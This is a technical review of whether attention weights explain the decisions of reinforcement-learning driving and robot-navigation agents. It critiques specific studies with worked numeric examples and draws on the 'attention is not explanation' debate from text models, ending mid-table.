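*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making* (Wan, Li and Kusari, 2024) applies ego-attention to driving on a simulated three-lane highway. Seven tokens represent the controlled car and the vehicles ahead of and behind it in its own lane and in the lanes to its left and right. Each token has five numbers: whether the vehicle is present, its position along and across the road, and its velocity in both directions. The network controls the throttle and steering directly.

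Wan and colleagues also examined the ten seconds before each lane change. They plotted the weight on the lead vehicle in the target lane against its distance, separating the lane changes by direction and starting lane. Nearer vehicles generally had larger weights. The weights also varied more at short distances than at long ones, which the researchers attribute to stronger interaction between nearby cars.

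The spread may be narrow at long distances simply because a weight can't go below 0. If distant vehicles usually have weights close to 0, there is little room for variation. The wide spread at short distances is more informative because it shows that distance alone doesn't determine the weight. But the simplest null baseline would produce the same general trend, and the paper doesn't compare its results with that baseline.

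Wan and colleagues also tracked the weights during one lane change, from the right lane to the middle. The weight on the lead vehicle in the middle lane rose gradually and peaked during the change, while the weight on the vehicle ahead in the right lane fell. They interpret this as the car looking for a gap. The manoeuvre itself could equally explain the shift in weights, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment with the pillars, because the car's own motion shapes the query.

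The two heads again had different roles, but not the same ones as at the intersection. Wan and colleagues describe the first as covering all the neighbouring vehicles and the second as focusing exclusively on the leader. "Exclusively" is too strong, since both heads increased their weight on the leader in the left lane in their lane-change example.

Wan and colleagues compared networks with one, two and four attention heads against a baseline without attention, over 100 episodes each. They measured time to collision, which is the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. It generally fell below 1 second more often with the attention networks than with the baseline, which also had the highest minimum. The researchers chose the two-head network for their analysis because it travelled the farthest without a crash and drove more cautiously than the other two attention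 networks.

They conclude that adding attention made the car a riskier driver, but extra training could also be the cause. The attention networks first imitated the baseline's driving, then went through their own reinforcement learning in a task that rewards speed. Either way, the car gave more weight to vehicles as they came closer and still had more close calls, so a large weight on a hazard doesn't necessarily mean the car is driving cautiously.

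### Causal graphs from attention weights

Wan and colleagues recognised that attention weights alone don't show why a model produces an output, so they used a method called iterative causal discovery. Causal discovery methods try to infer which variables influence which others from patterns of correlation, without an experiment.

They collected the attention weights from the ten seconds before each lane change and arranged them in a matrix A. They then computed K = AAᵀ and, for each pair of vehicles i and j, a correlation coefficient:

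ρᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ / √(Kᵢᵢ Kⱼⱼ)

For this to compare vehicles, A needs one row per vehicle and one column per moment. The method next tests whether two vehicles' weights remain correlated once it has accounted for the weights of others. For one other vehicle k, the usual measure is the partial correlation:

ρᵢⱼ.ₖ = (ρᵢⱼ − ρᵢₖρⱼₖ) / √((1 − ρᵢₖ²)(1 − ρⱼₖ²))

If the partial correlation is close to zero, the method removes the link between i and j. It then infers the direction of some remaining links from their pattern. The resulting graphs linked the agent's car to the leader and follower in the left lane before it moved left, and mainly to the leader in the right lane before it moved right. A second version, with time steps five seconds apart, linked the car to both the leader and the follower in the target lane. The researchers conclude from this that the car's action depends causally on the vehicles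 in the lane it is moving into.

However, the graph doesn't include the car's throttle or steering. Every node is a series of attention weights, and the node for the agent's car is the weight on its own token. An arrow from the left leader to the agent's car is therefore at most a claim that the weight on the leader influences the weight on the agent's car.

This method also has a problem with weights that add up to 1, because when one weight rises, the total of the others must fall. With three tokens whose weights have equal variance, the ordinary correlation between any two is −0.5. The partial correlation is then (−0.5 − 0.25) / 0.75 = −1, a perfect negative relationship, even if no vehicle influences another. The same happens with seven tokens when the test accounts for the other five. Tests that account for fewer vehicles avoid a correlation of −1, but the fixed total still affects the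 correlations they start from.

The printed formula raises a further doubt because it doesn't subtract each vehicle's average weight. If one token has weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 and another has 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, they move in exactly opposite directions and their ordinary correlation is −1. The printed formula gives 0.73 / 0.77, or about +0.95. The researchers' software may subtract the averages anyway, but the paper doesn't mention it.

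The graphs are also hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues define a circle at the end of a link inconsistently. In the methods section it means a relationship that the data can't determine, and in the results section it means no causal relationship. They acknowledge that the first set of graphs contains spurious links between other vehicles, which is why they added the version with time steps.

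Wan and colleagues' data come only from around lane changes. Testing whether a vehicle in the left lane triggers a change would also require moments when a similar vehicle was there and the car stayed in its lane. A better test would be to remove the left leader from the input at a recorded moment and see whether the steering changes. This would have been a small addition, because the input already marks whether each vehicle is present. Wan and colleagues note that Kim and Canny did something similar in 2017 for driving from camera images, masking the regions with high attention one by one and measuring the effect on the model's performance.

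### Attention between pedestrians

Later crowd robots also use attention between people. In *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2022) explain why with an example in which person A forces person B to step in front of the robot, which then has to respond to something that happened between A and B. Their network first uses eight attention heads to update each visible person's vector with information from the others. A second attention layer with one head then weights the resulting vectors for the robot.

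This is a sensible way to represent a crowd, but it makes the second layer's weights harder to read. Suppose each layer has one head, and the first layer makes A's new vector from 0.8 of A and 0.2 of B, and B's from 0.6 of A and 0.4 of B. The second layer then gives A a weight of 0.3 and B a weight of 0.7. A picture of the second layer's weights would show B as the main concern, but A's share of the final mixture is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66, and B's is 0.34. The local maps of Chen and colleagues cause a milder form of the same problem, since each person's vector includes information about their neighbours.

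Liu and colleagues also predict where people will walk and penalise the robot for entering those paths. Without the predictions, attention between people made little difference in this comparison. That version succeeded in 67% of tests, compared with 64% for an earlier network that modelled only the interactions between the robot and each person, and 69% for ORCA.

*Structured Graph Network for Constrained Robot Crowd Navigation with Low Fidelity Simulation* (2024) accounts for walls and furniture, which a list of pedestrians leaves out. It uses attention to model interactions between the robot and people, among people, and between people and obstacles, and reports better navigation in simulation and in the real world. The system also represents the scene in a new way, so we can't attribute the improvement to attention alone.

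*Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) criticises earlier methods for treating pedestrians as points on a plane. It uses the robot's camera view instead, and applies attention to infer pedestrians' intentions from visual cues. Better navigation would support the use of those cues, but it wouldn't show that the network has inferred the intentions of the pedestrians it weights heavily. To test that, researchers could show the robot two pedestrians on the same path at the same speed, one facing the robot and one looking away, and check whether both the weight and the robot's movement differ between the two cases.

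## Does attention rise when danger rises?

Most attention pictures from studies of drones, crowds and traffic show a few moments that the researchers picked. Benabdelouahad and colleagues scored danger numerically and compared it with attention at thousands of moments. Their paper, for the August 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference, also tests whether the reward affects where attention goes, by comparing simulated cars that share one network design but learned from different rewards.

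### Three rewards for one network design

The cars drive through real traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025) supplied the training and testing tools. In its main set-up, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and don't react to the agent, so the car behind may hit an agent that drives more slowly than the original driver did. Each drive lasts up to 80 time steps of a tenth of a second, but ends early if the agent hits something, leaves the road or runs a red light.

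Benabdelouahad and colleagues call their three agents basic, minimal and complete. In the rewards below, a condition in square brackets equals 1 if it is true at that time step and 0 otherwise, and TTC is the time to collision in seconds.

basic = −[collision] − [off the road] − [red light]

minimal = basic − 0.2 [off the route] + 0.2 [progress]

complete = minimal + 0.2 [comfort] − 0.1 [speeding] − 0.2 max(0, 1 − TTC/1.5)

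The last term is a penalty for being close to a collision. It starts when the TTC falls below 1.5 seconds and grows to 0.2 as the TTC approaches zero.

An agent that moves forward along its route at all 80 steps earns 16 points for progress before discounting, while a collision subtracts 1 point. If the minimal agent crashes halfway, it loses that point and the chance to earn up to 8 more for progress.

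All three agents drive well by the usual measure, which is the percentage of drives without a collision, a departure from the road or a red-light violation. Averaged over three training runs, the basic agent scores 96.7%, the minimal agent 97.3% and the complete agent 97.4%.

### Turning attention and danger into numbers

The network's first attention layer has 16 queries and two heads, so it produces 32 sets of weights. The researchers averaged these sets, then added up the weights for each kind of token. All the other road users are combined in one total, so a rise in it doesn't show which of them gained weight. A parked van could gain weight while the car on a collision course loses some.

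Averaging can also hide a specialised query. For example, if one of the 32 sets put 64% of its weight on other road users and the other 31 put 2% on them, the average would be only 3.9%, which would suggest that the agent pays them little attention.

The 16 queries stay fixed after training. If the network encodes each token separately up to this layer, a token's score before the softmax depends only on that token's own contents. A car can score higher because it is near or approaching, but not because it blocks the planned route, since the route is in other tokens. The network can combine the car and route information only in later computations, which these attention weights don't show.

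For danger, the researchers estimated the time to collision with each road user and took the smallest value:

TTC = (d − g) / closing speed

R = 1 − TTC/3, with R kept between 0 and 1

Here d is the distance between the centres of the two vehicles, and g allows for their size. If d is 20 metres, g is 5 metres and the gap closes at 10 metres per second, the TTC is 1.5 seconds and the risk score R is 0.5. The researchers call a moment calm when R is below 0.2, which means a TTC above 2.4 seconds.

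The printed formula for closing speed is doubtful. It multiplies the difference between the two cars' speeds by the cosine of an angle, apparently the difference between their headings. Two cars driving straight at each other at 10 metres per second would then have a closing speed of 0, and so would any car crossing at a right angle. The software may use a better formula, but if it uses the printed one, "danger" here mostly means catching up with slower traffic.

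### Why pooling drives can hide a relation

Benabdelouahad and colleagues measured the relation with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if attention always rises when risk rises, and −1 if it always falls. With d now standing for the difference between a moment's two ranks and n for the number of moments, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). Here is an invented case with two drives of three moments each:

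| Moment | Risk | Attention to road users | Risk rank | Attention rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive A, first | 0.1 | 4% | 1 | 3 |
| Drive A, second | 0.2 | 5% | 2 | 4 |
| Drive A, third | 0.3 | 7% | 3 | 6 |
| Drive B, first | 0.6 | 2% | 4 | 1 |
| Drive B, second | 0.7 | 3% | 5 | 2 |
| Drive B, third | 0.8 | 6% | 6 | 5 |

Within each drive, attention rises at every step, so both correlations are 1. Across all six moments, the squared differences add up to 36 and the correlation is −0.03. Drive B has higher risk but less attention overall, perhaps because its road is more complicated. This difference between the drives cancels the positive relation within each one.

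The problem is familiar from studies that measure the same people repeatedly. *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) gives an invented data set of ten people in which the correlation within people is 0.96. Averaging each person's five measurements into one leaves a correlation of only 0.13 across people.

Benabdelouahad and colleagues therefore computed one correlation per drive and averaged them using Fisher's z-transform, which stretches out values near 1 and −1 before averaging and reverses the stretch afterwards.

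### Attention usually rose with risk

The complete agent's attention to road users tended to rise with the risk score, with an average correlation of 0.291 (95% interval 0.125 to 0.442) across 31 of its 50 drives. The researchers left out the other 19 because the risk score barely changed in them. Attention to road points tended to fall as risk rose. Pooling all 3,676 time steps from the 50 drives gave a correlation of only 0.088 for road users.

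The researchers describe the pooled figure as a 3.3-fold underestimate. But the pooled figure also includes the 19 drives with little change in risk, which the other figure leaves out. A pooled correlation for the same 31 drives would show how much of the gap comes from pooling itself.

The average correlation of 0.291 is decent evidence of a modest relation between risk and attention. The paper also reports that 80.6% of the individual correlations were statistically significant, but that percentage is much weaker evidence because risk and attention both change gradually. A car that is close now will probably still be close a tenth of a second later, so 80 time steps provide far fewer than 80 independent observations.

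Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, showed how badly this can mislead by simulating brain cells whose activity drifted at random, independently of the task. A standard test still linked 42% of them to the value of an action, when chance should have produced slightly less than 10%. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, neuroscientists dealt with such "nonsense correlations" by generating their own chance baselines, some from artificial sessions. For the cars, one could pair the attention from each drive with the risk from a different drive and count how many pairs pass the test.

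The average is more reliable because unrelated drifts should produce negative correlations about as often as positive ones. Its interval also seems to reflect the differences between drives, since treating every time step as independent would have given a much narrower interval, roughly 0.25 to 0.33.

However, the agent could simply be giving more weight to anything nearby, which could produce the same correlation because road users with a short time to collision are usually close. The number of road users doesn't explain the result, since accounting for it only changed the correlation from 0.262 to 0.247. The study did not include the same check for distance, which is the most important alternative to rule out here.

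The researchers measured how evenly attention was spread over the five kinds of token and found that it became slightly more even in danger, rather than narrowing onto the threat. They had expected it to become less even, but the result makes sense because the weight moved from the largest category, road points, to a small one.

### Selecting drives for the result

The paper's most striking figures come from 16 drives with a correlation above 0.3. In these drives, the complete agent's attention to road users rose from 3.9% at low risk to 6.8% at high risk. The average correlation was 0.522, with an interval from 0.456 to 0.582.

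If only drives with correlations above 0.3 are averaged, the average has to be above 0.3, even if those correlations arose by chance. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this circular analysis: researchers use the data to select cases that show an effect, then use the same data to test for it. They recommend selecting with one part of the data and testing with another. For instance, the drives could have been selected using the first half of each drive and tested using the second.

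The reported p-value for the rise in attention, about 10⁻²³, has the same problem. The calculation also almost certainly treats time steps as independent observations, though they came from only 16 drives.

The minimal agent's attention to road users also rose, from 2.5% to 4.6%. This was a larger proportional rise than the complete agent's, even though the minimal agent had no penalty for a short time to collision. So this comparison gives little reason to think that the penalty made attention more responsive to danger.

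### The reward changed attention to the route

The agents differed most in their total attention weight on the ten tokens for the planned route, which was 33.5% for the minimal agent, 16.4% for the complete agent and 7.1% for the basic agent.

The basic agent's low figure makes sense, since the agent earns nothing for following the route. But the figure comes from only 3 drives totaling 157 time steps, while the others come from 50 drives each. Comparing averages over different drives can exaggerate a difference. For example, the basic agent's average weight on road points was 63.2%, 11 percentage points above the complete agent's, but on one drive that both agents attempted, the figures were 47.6% and 41.9%, a gap of about 6 percentage points.

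Benabdelouahad and colleagues say that attention to the route follows the navigation reward, but this doesn't explain why the minimal and complete agents differ in that attention, because their printed navigation rewards are identical. The complete reward adds a time-to-collision penalty, a speeding penalty, and a comfort bonus as large as the bonus for progress. Any of these could have made the route relatively less important, though the researchers credit the time-to-collision penalty with moving attention away from it.

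The agents may have learned from rewards other than those printed. Charraut and colleagues, who supplied the basic and minimal agents, list an off-route penalty of 0.6, not the printed 0.2. Benabdelouahad and colleagues trained the complete agent themselves. If the minimal agent lost 0.6 for leaving the route and the complete agent lost 0.2, that difference alone might explain much of the gap.

The complete agent gave the route 17.1 points less attention weight than the minimal agent did. Of that, 9.4 points went to road points, only 1.4 to other road users, and the rest to the agent's own car and the traffic lights.

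### Correcting for the number of tokens

To correct for the large number of road points, the researchers divided each category's share of the attention by its share of the tokens. A result of 1 means the category got as much attention as it would if all tokens were weighted equally. The table shows the complete agent's figures, with the share for traffic lights calculated by subtraction.

| Kind of token | Number | Share of tokens | Share of attention | Corrected attention |
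|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned route | 10 | 3.6% | 16.4% | 4.6 |
| Agent's own car | 5 | 1.8% | 5.0% | 2.8 |
| Traffic lights | 25 | 8.9% | 20.9% | 2.3 |
| Road points | 200 | 71.4% | 52.1% | 0.73 |
| Other road users | 40 | 14.3% | 5.6% | 0.39 |

Per token, other road users got the least attention, about half as much as road points. Even at high risk in the 16 selected drives, their corrected attention was only 0.48. The paper reports that road-user tokens got 5 to 8 times as much weight as road-point tokens during danger, but that figure comes from a single drive.

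The correction counts all 40 road-user tokens even when a street has fewer than eight road users and some of those tokens are empty. It also can't support the comparisons between agents, although the paper suggests it does. Every agent has ten route tokens, so dividing by their share leaves the ratio of 33.5% to 16.4% unchanged.

### A "vigilance prior" in 16 of 26 drives

The researchers also compared how much attention the two agents gave road users in calm moments, when the time-to-collision penalty is zero. Both agents had enough calm moments for this comparison in 26 drives. The complete agent gave road users more weight than the other agent in 16 of these drives, by an average of 151%. The researchers call this a "vigilance prior", a habit of watching road users that the agent learned from the penalty.

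Coin flips would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 10 about a third of the time. The average of 151% leaves out the 10 drives in which the gap was absent or reversed, so it had to be positive. It also depends heavily on drives in which the minimal agent's share was tiny. In one drive, the complete agent's 4.2% against the minimal agent's 0.6% counts as a gap of 564%. In another, 14.4% against 7.7% counts as 86%, though the difference in percentage points is nearly twice as large. Over all 50 drives, including the calm ones, the complete agent gave road users 5.6% of its attention and the minimal agent gave them 4.2%, a gap of about a third.

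The agents also drove differently, so they did not face the same situations. The researchers acknowledge this for the vigilance result, but it applies equally to their finding that, in 5 of the 16 strongly correlated drives, attention rose with risk in the complete agent and fell in the minimal one. They suggest the minimal agent was looking at the road to plan an escape, but they have no data to test this. Feeding both networks the same recorded scenes would make the comparison fair.

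### Counts that disagree

Several numbers in the paper conflict with each other:

| Item | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Complete agent's drives with enough change in risk | 31 | 28, which is the minimal agent's number |
| Drives behind the basic agent's route share | 50 | 3 |
| Correlation required for the 16 selected drives | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5, with an example at 0.30 |
| What the two agents saw | "Identical inputs" | Different situations, because they drove differently |

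A table also lists the "top three" vigilance gaps as 564%, 129% and 86%. If these were the largest of the 16, the average could be at most 119%, not the reported 151%. None of these slips invalidates the average correlation of 0.291, but the second and fourth make the comparisons between agents look firmer than they are.

### A diagnostic of the reward

Benabdelouahad and colleagues claim only that the reward shapes attention in predictable ways. They cite the dispute over attention in text models and don't claim that attention explains the cars' decisions. A developer who adds a penalty for close calls could check whether the trained network gives other road users more weight. The researchers say such checks should complement safety testing, not replace it.

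This is a reasonable use to propose, but it needs more than one trained network per reward. All three agents in the attention analysis started from the same random seed, and the researchers argue that this leaves the reward as the only difference. A shared seed gives the networks the same starting point, but it doesn't show how much two networks trained with the same reward would differ if their seeds were different. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) compared text models over ten runs and found that attention could become extremely unstable on some data sets. The driving agents' accuracy figures already cover three seeds, so extending the attention analysis to all three should have taken fairly little extra work.

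In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents that played Atari games equally well had different attention profiles if they had learned with different algorithms. Attention can therefore reveal differences that don't show up in scores. But an unusual profile doesn't by itself show that the reward caused it, since the algorithm may have.

More attention to road users did not go with safer driving in these tests either. The complete agent, supposedly more vigilant, ended 8 of its 50 drives early by colliding or leaving the road, while the paper reports no early endings for the minimal agent on the same drives. An accuracy of 97.4% would suggest one or two failures in 50. The paper doesn't explain the difference, or why the minimal agent's 50 drives contain 3,718 time steps when full-length drives would contain 4,000.

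The paper's highest correlation between attention and risk in a single drive is 0.99, from a drive in which the basic agent crashed after 39 time steps. Risk rises steadily as a car heads into a collision, so any attention total that rises with it will have a correlation close to 1, whether or not the agent brakes.

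## Why can a heavily weighted obstacle have little effect on the action?

An attention layer multiplies each weight by a value vector, and a picture of the weights leaves out the values. In the earlier example, a robot faces a wall, a pedestrian and a gap, with weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose each token's value vector is a single number that raises or lowers a "steer right" score. The robot steers right if the weighted total is above zero and left if it is below.

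### Adding the values to the example

| Token | Weight | Push | Contribution | Total without this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 1.193 |
| Pedestrian | 0.245 | 2.0 | 0.489 | −0.031 |
| Gap | 0.090 | −1.0 | −0.090 | 0.611 |

The contributions add up to 0.466, so the robot steers right. The pedestrian has just over a third of the wall's weight but contributes seven times as much.

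The last column comes from deleting one token and rescaling the other weights so that they add up to 1 again. Without the pedestrian, the wall's weight becomes 0.881 and the gap's 0.119, the total falls to −0.031, and the robot steers left. Without the wall, the total rises to 1.193 and the robot still steers right, even though anyone explaining that turn from a heat map would have named the wall as the cause.

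The wall does affect the score, though. Deleting it moves the total by 0.727, which is more than the 0.497 from deleting the pedestrian. With a for a token's weight, v for its push and T for the total, deleting the token changes the total by

a/(1 − a) × (T − v)

The wall has a large weight but a weak push, so it mainly dilutes the pedestrian's push. Removing the wall would not change the action of a robot that only chooses between left and right, but it would make a robot that turns in proportion to the score turn more than twice as sharply.

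The formula also makes small weights easier to interpret than large ones. Deleting a token with a weight of 0.01 changes the total T by only about 1% of the difference between T and the token's push v, so the token has little effect in this layer unless its push is very large. A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, because deleting a token whose push equals the total changes nothing.

Two similar obstacles can also make each other's influence hard to detect. If a second pedestrian with the same score and push joins the first, the total is 0.768. Deleting either one brings the total back to 0.466, so the robot still steers right. It steers left only if both are deleted.

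### Large weights on small values

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted value vector instead of the weight alone. Their measure, norm-weighted attention, is ‖αf(x)‖, where α is the attention weight and f(x) is a token's value vector after the layer's output matrix is applied. Some driving researchers correct attention weights for the number of tokens, but this correction doesn't account for the value vectors.

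Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, a language model whose attention many researchers had already mapped. BERT often gives very large weights to a separator token, which marks the end of a passage and has no meaning of its own. Earlier experiments had found that changing those weights barely affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues offered the explanation that the separator's value vector tended to be shorter when its weight was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

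Learning this arrangement can help a network because attention weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the input matters. Surplus weight has little effect on the output if it goes to a token with a tiny value vector. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks, and one of the humanoid robots described earlier has a token set aside for this purpose. The published description of Thomas and colleagues' drone includes no such token, so the far walls that received much of its attention weight could have been acting as a sink. The lengths of the walls' value vectors would help settle this, but the researchers didn't report them.

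In the worked example, norm-weighted attention is 0.067 for the wall, 0.489 for the pedestrian and 0.090 for the gap, so the pedestrian ranks first. But the measure is a length, which has no sign, so it doesn't show that the gap pushes the other way. Real value vectors also have many entries, and later layers may use different entries for different decisions. A wall whose long value vector affects only the robot's speed would still look important in a picture meant to explain the robot's steering.

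Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, added direction to the measure. With ṽ for a token's value vector after the output matrix and o for the layer's output, a token's contribution weight is

c = α × (‖ṽ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, ṽ)

The cosine is 1 if the value vector points the same way as the output, 0 if the two are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Contribution weights add up to 1 but can be negative. In the worked example they are 0.14 for the wall, 1.05 for the pedestrian and −0.19 for the gap.

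Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared this measure with others on four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ranked the tokens by each measure, set the value vectors of the top-ranked ones to zero, and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. Removing tokens by contribution weight did the most damage, norm-weighted attention came next, and raw attention did the least. They also removed the lowest-ranked tokens, which should do little damage if the ranking is good, and the measures ranked in the same order from best to worst. They left sink tokens out of the main comparison because deleting them hurts the models badly and would have put the attention-based rankings at a disadvantage.

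This is good evidence that attention weights and values together explain more than weights alone. But explaining a robot's behavior requires measuring how each token aligns with the action, because a token can point in the same direction as the layer's output and still reduce the turn.

Both corrected measures also depend on which push value counts as zero. Suppose the network adds 1 to every push in the example and the next layer subtracts 1 from the total. The weights add up to 1, so the two changes cancel and the robot behaves exactly as before. But the wall's contribution becomes 0.732 and the pedestrian's 0.734, so the two look almost equally important. Deleting tokens and rescaling still gives the same results, which is a reason to trust it more than either measure.

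### Paths around the attention layer

Many networks add a layer's input back to its output, which is called a residual connection. The agent of Zambaldi and colleagues does this, so each cell keeps its original information alongside whatever it gathers by attention. The crowd robot of Chen and colleagues uses a different bypass, in which the last part of its network receives the robot's own state directly, along with the attention-weighted summary of the crowd.

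A path that bypasses attention can make every attention weight unimportant to the action. If the robot's own state in the example adds 1.5 to the score through such a path, the total is 1.966. Deleting the pedestrian lowers it to 1.469, and the robot still steers right. The attention weights haven't changed, but deleting any single token no longer reverses the turn.

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi et al., 2021) measured how much of each token's new vector in BERT comes from other tokens rather than from the token itself. Based on attention weights alone, the share from other tokens was 97%. Including the lengths of the value vectors lowered the estimate to 85%, and adding the residual connection lowered it to 22%. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the result, lowered it to 19%.

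The share also fell from 37% in a tiny version of BERT to 15% in a large one. A small policy may therefore rely on attention more than a large language model does, though this is a guess based on text models. The measurement also leaves out the feed-forward network that processes each token after each attention layer.

### Attention rollout

With several layers, the tokens that the last layer weights are already mixtures. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original input. For each layer, it averages the attention over the heads into a matrix W and allows for the residual connection with

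A = 0.5W + 0.5I

where I is the identity matrix, in which every token takes everything from itself. It then multiplies the matrices of all the layers together.

In the earlier example of attention between pedestrians, the second layer gave person B a weight of 0.7, but the first layer had already mixed B's vector with A's. If the second layer's query comes from A, rollout gives B only 0.31.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that attention and the residual connection count equally. The measurements on BERT suggest a split closer to 0.2 for attention and 0.8 for the residual connection, and with that split B's share falls to 0.16.

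Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer network trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a blank, measured how much the prediction changed, and correlated these changes with attention.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
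| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Rollout does much better than raw attention in the last layers, where raw attention is a poor guide, but worse in the first layer. With only one attention layer, rollout just halves every weight and adds the other half to the query's own token. The order of the other tokens stays the same, so rollout can't help with a single-layer policy.

The improvement also didn't carry over well to a larger model. On a compact version of BERT trained to judge sentiment, raw attention in the last layer correlated at 0.09 with a gradient-based measure of importance, and rollout at 0.13. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because rollout makes many simplifying assumptions.

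Rollout ignores the value vectors and gives the same result whichever output one wants to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classifiers. For a drone with four actions, it would give the same picture for turning left as for turning right. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies rollout but uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout calculation encodes, not for what happens to the network's internal vectors.

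### Cells that contain their surroundings

Mixing can also happen before the first attention layer. Suppose a drone's convolutional network has three layers of 3 × 3 filters, each moving two pixels at a time. Each cell of the resulting feature map depends on a patch of 15 × 15 pixels, and neighbouring patches overlap because they are only 8 pixels apart. A cell that appears over a gap may therefore have a large weight because of the edge of the wall next to it.

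Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, make the same point about text. When a recurrent network processes a sentence in both directions before attention is applied, each word's vector contains information from the whole sentence. The attention weight therefore applies to the word in its context, but a heat map shows it on the word alone.

The amount of mixing seems to matter. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, deleted the most heavily weighted word from the input and counted how often the model's decision changed. It rarely changed with any of the models. It changed in 4.8% of cases with BERT, which mixes words extensively before the final attention layer, 6.2% with recurrent networks, 8.0% with a network that processes each word separately, and 9.3% with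 a convolutional network, which mixes only neighbouring words.

The convolutional result is mildly encouraging for drones that apply attention directly to a feature map. Yang and colleagues' robot is more like BERT, because self-attention mixes its cells first.

### "Attention is not explanation"

Researchers argued about most of these problems in 2019, using text models that were small by today's standards. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks with an attention layer on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

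The first test used Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Between attention and gradients, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the data sets. On film reviews it was 0.37, which means the two measures ranked about 69% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Scores obtained by deleting words one at a time showed similarly weak agreement with attention.

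Jain and Wallace also tested a simpler network that processes each word separately before attention. Its attention weights agreed much better with gradients, at 0.65 on film reviews and between 0.48 and 0.84 overall. They suspected that the recurrent network scored low because it mixes information between words.

For the second test, they kept the trained network's word vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times. In many cases the prediction barely changed, even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 in classification. In one negative film review, most of the weight was on the word "waste", but the search found weights that favoured "was" and gave the same prediction. On records of patients with diabetes, where a few words are enough to determine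 the answer, changing the weights did change the prediction.

Similarly, the robot in the worked example could steer exactly as before with no weight on the wall. Weights of 0 for the wall, 0.489 for the pedestrian and 0.511 for the gap also give a total of 0.466.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients and deletion don't definitively show how a network works either, and that the network's attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the weights they found. They also acknowledged that a prediction may have several valid explanations.

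### Deleting the most heavily weighted sentence

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested text classifiers the way the worked example tests the wall, by setting a weight to zero, rescaling the rest and checking whether the decision changed. In one set of models, the final attention layer weighted whole sentences. There were usually ten or fewer per document, which is close to the number of people or cars in a navigation scene.

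In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the data set, neither deleting the top-ranked sentence nor deleting a random one changed the decision. In 8% to 12%, only deleting the top-ranked sentence changed it, and the reverse was much rarer. So attention contained information about importance, but the top-ranked sentence usually wasn't necessary for the decision. Several sentences may support the same decision, like the two pedestrians in the example.

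They then deleted items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. Ranking by gradients often required fewer deletions than ranking by attention. For every model that mixed information between words before attention, the gradient ranking needed fewer deletions at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without such mixing, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better, and far fewer deletions were enough to change the decision.

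Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. They limited this conclusion to text classification and to a model's final attention layer, and noted that multi-headed attention and self-attention might behave differently. Most navigation agents use one or both of these mechanisms.

### The reply: attention is not *not* explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights. Film reviews in Wiegreffe and Pinter's data average 179 words, and a two-way classifier turns the weights on all those words into one number, so it is unsurprising that other weights give the same number. Jain and Wallace also searched separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce the alternative weights.

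To check whether the models needed attention, Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained versions that gave every word the same weight. This made almost no difference on two sets of news articles. They dropped those sets from the later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

They also trained eight copies of the model from different random seeds to see how much attention varies with the seed alone. On the diabetes records, the weights for patients without the disease differed a good deal between copies, which makes the different weights that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

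Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from a trained recurrent model and used them in a simple network that sees each word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help this network. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect. The last column uses weights from a second recurrent model, which they trained to copy the first model's predictions while using different attention.

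| Data | Recurrent model, learned attention | Recurrent model, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, learned weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
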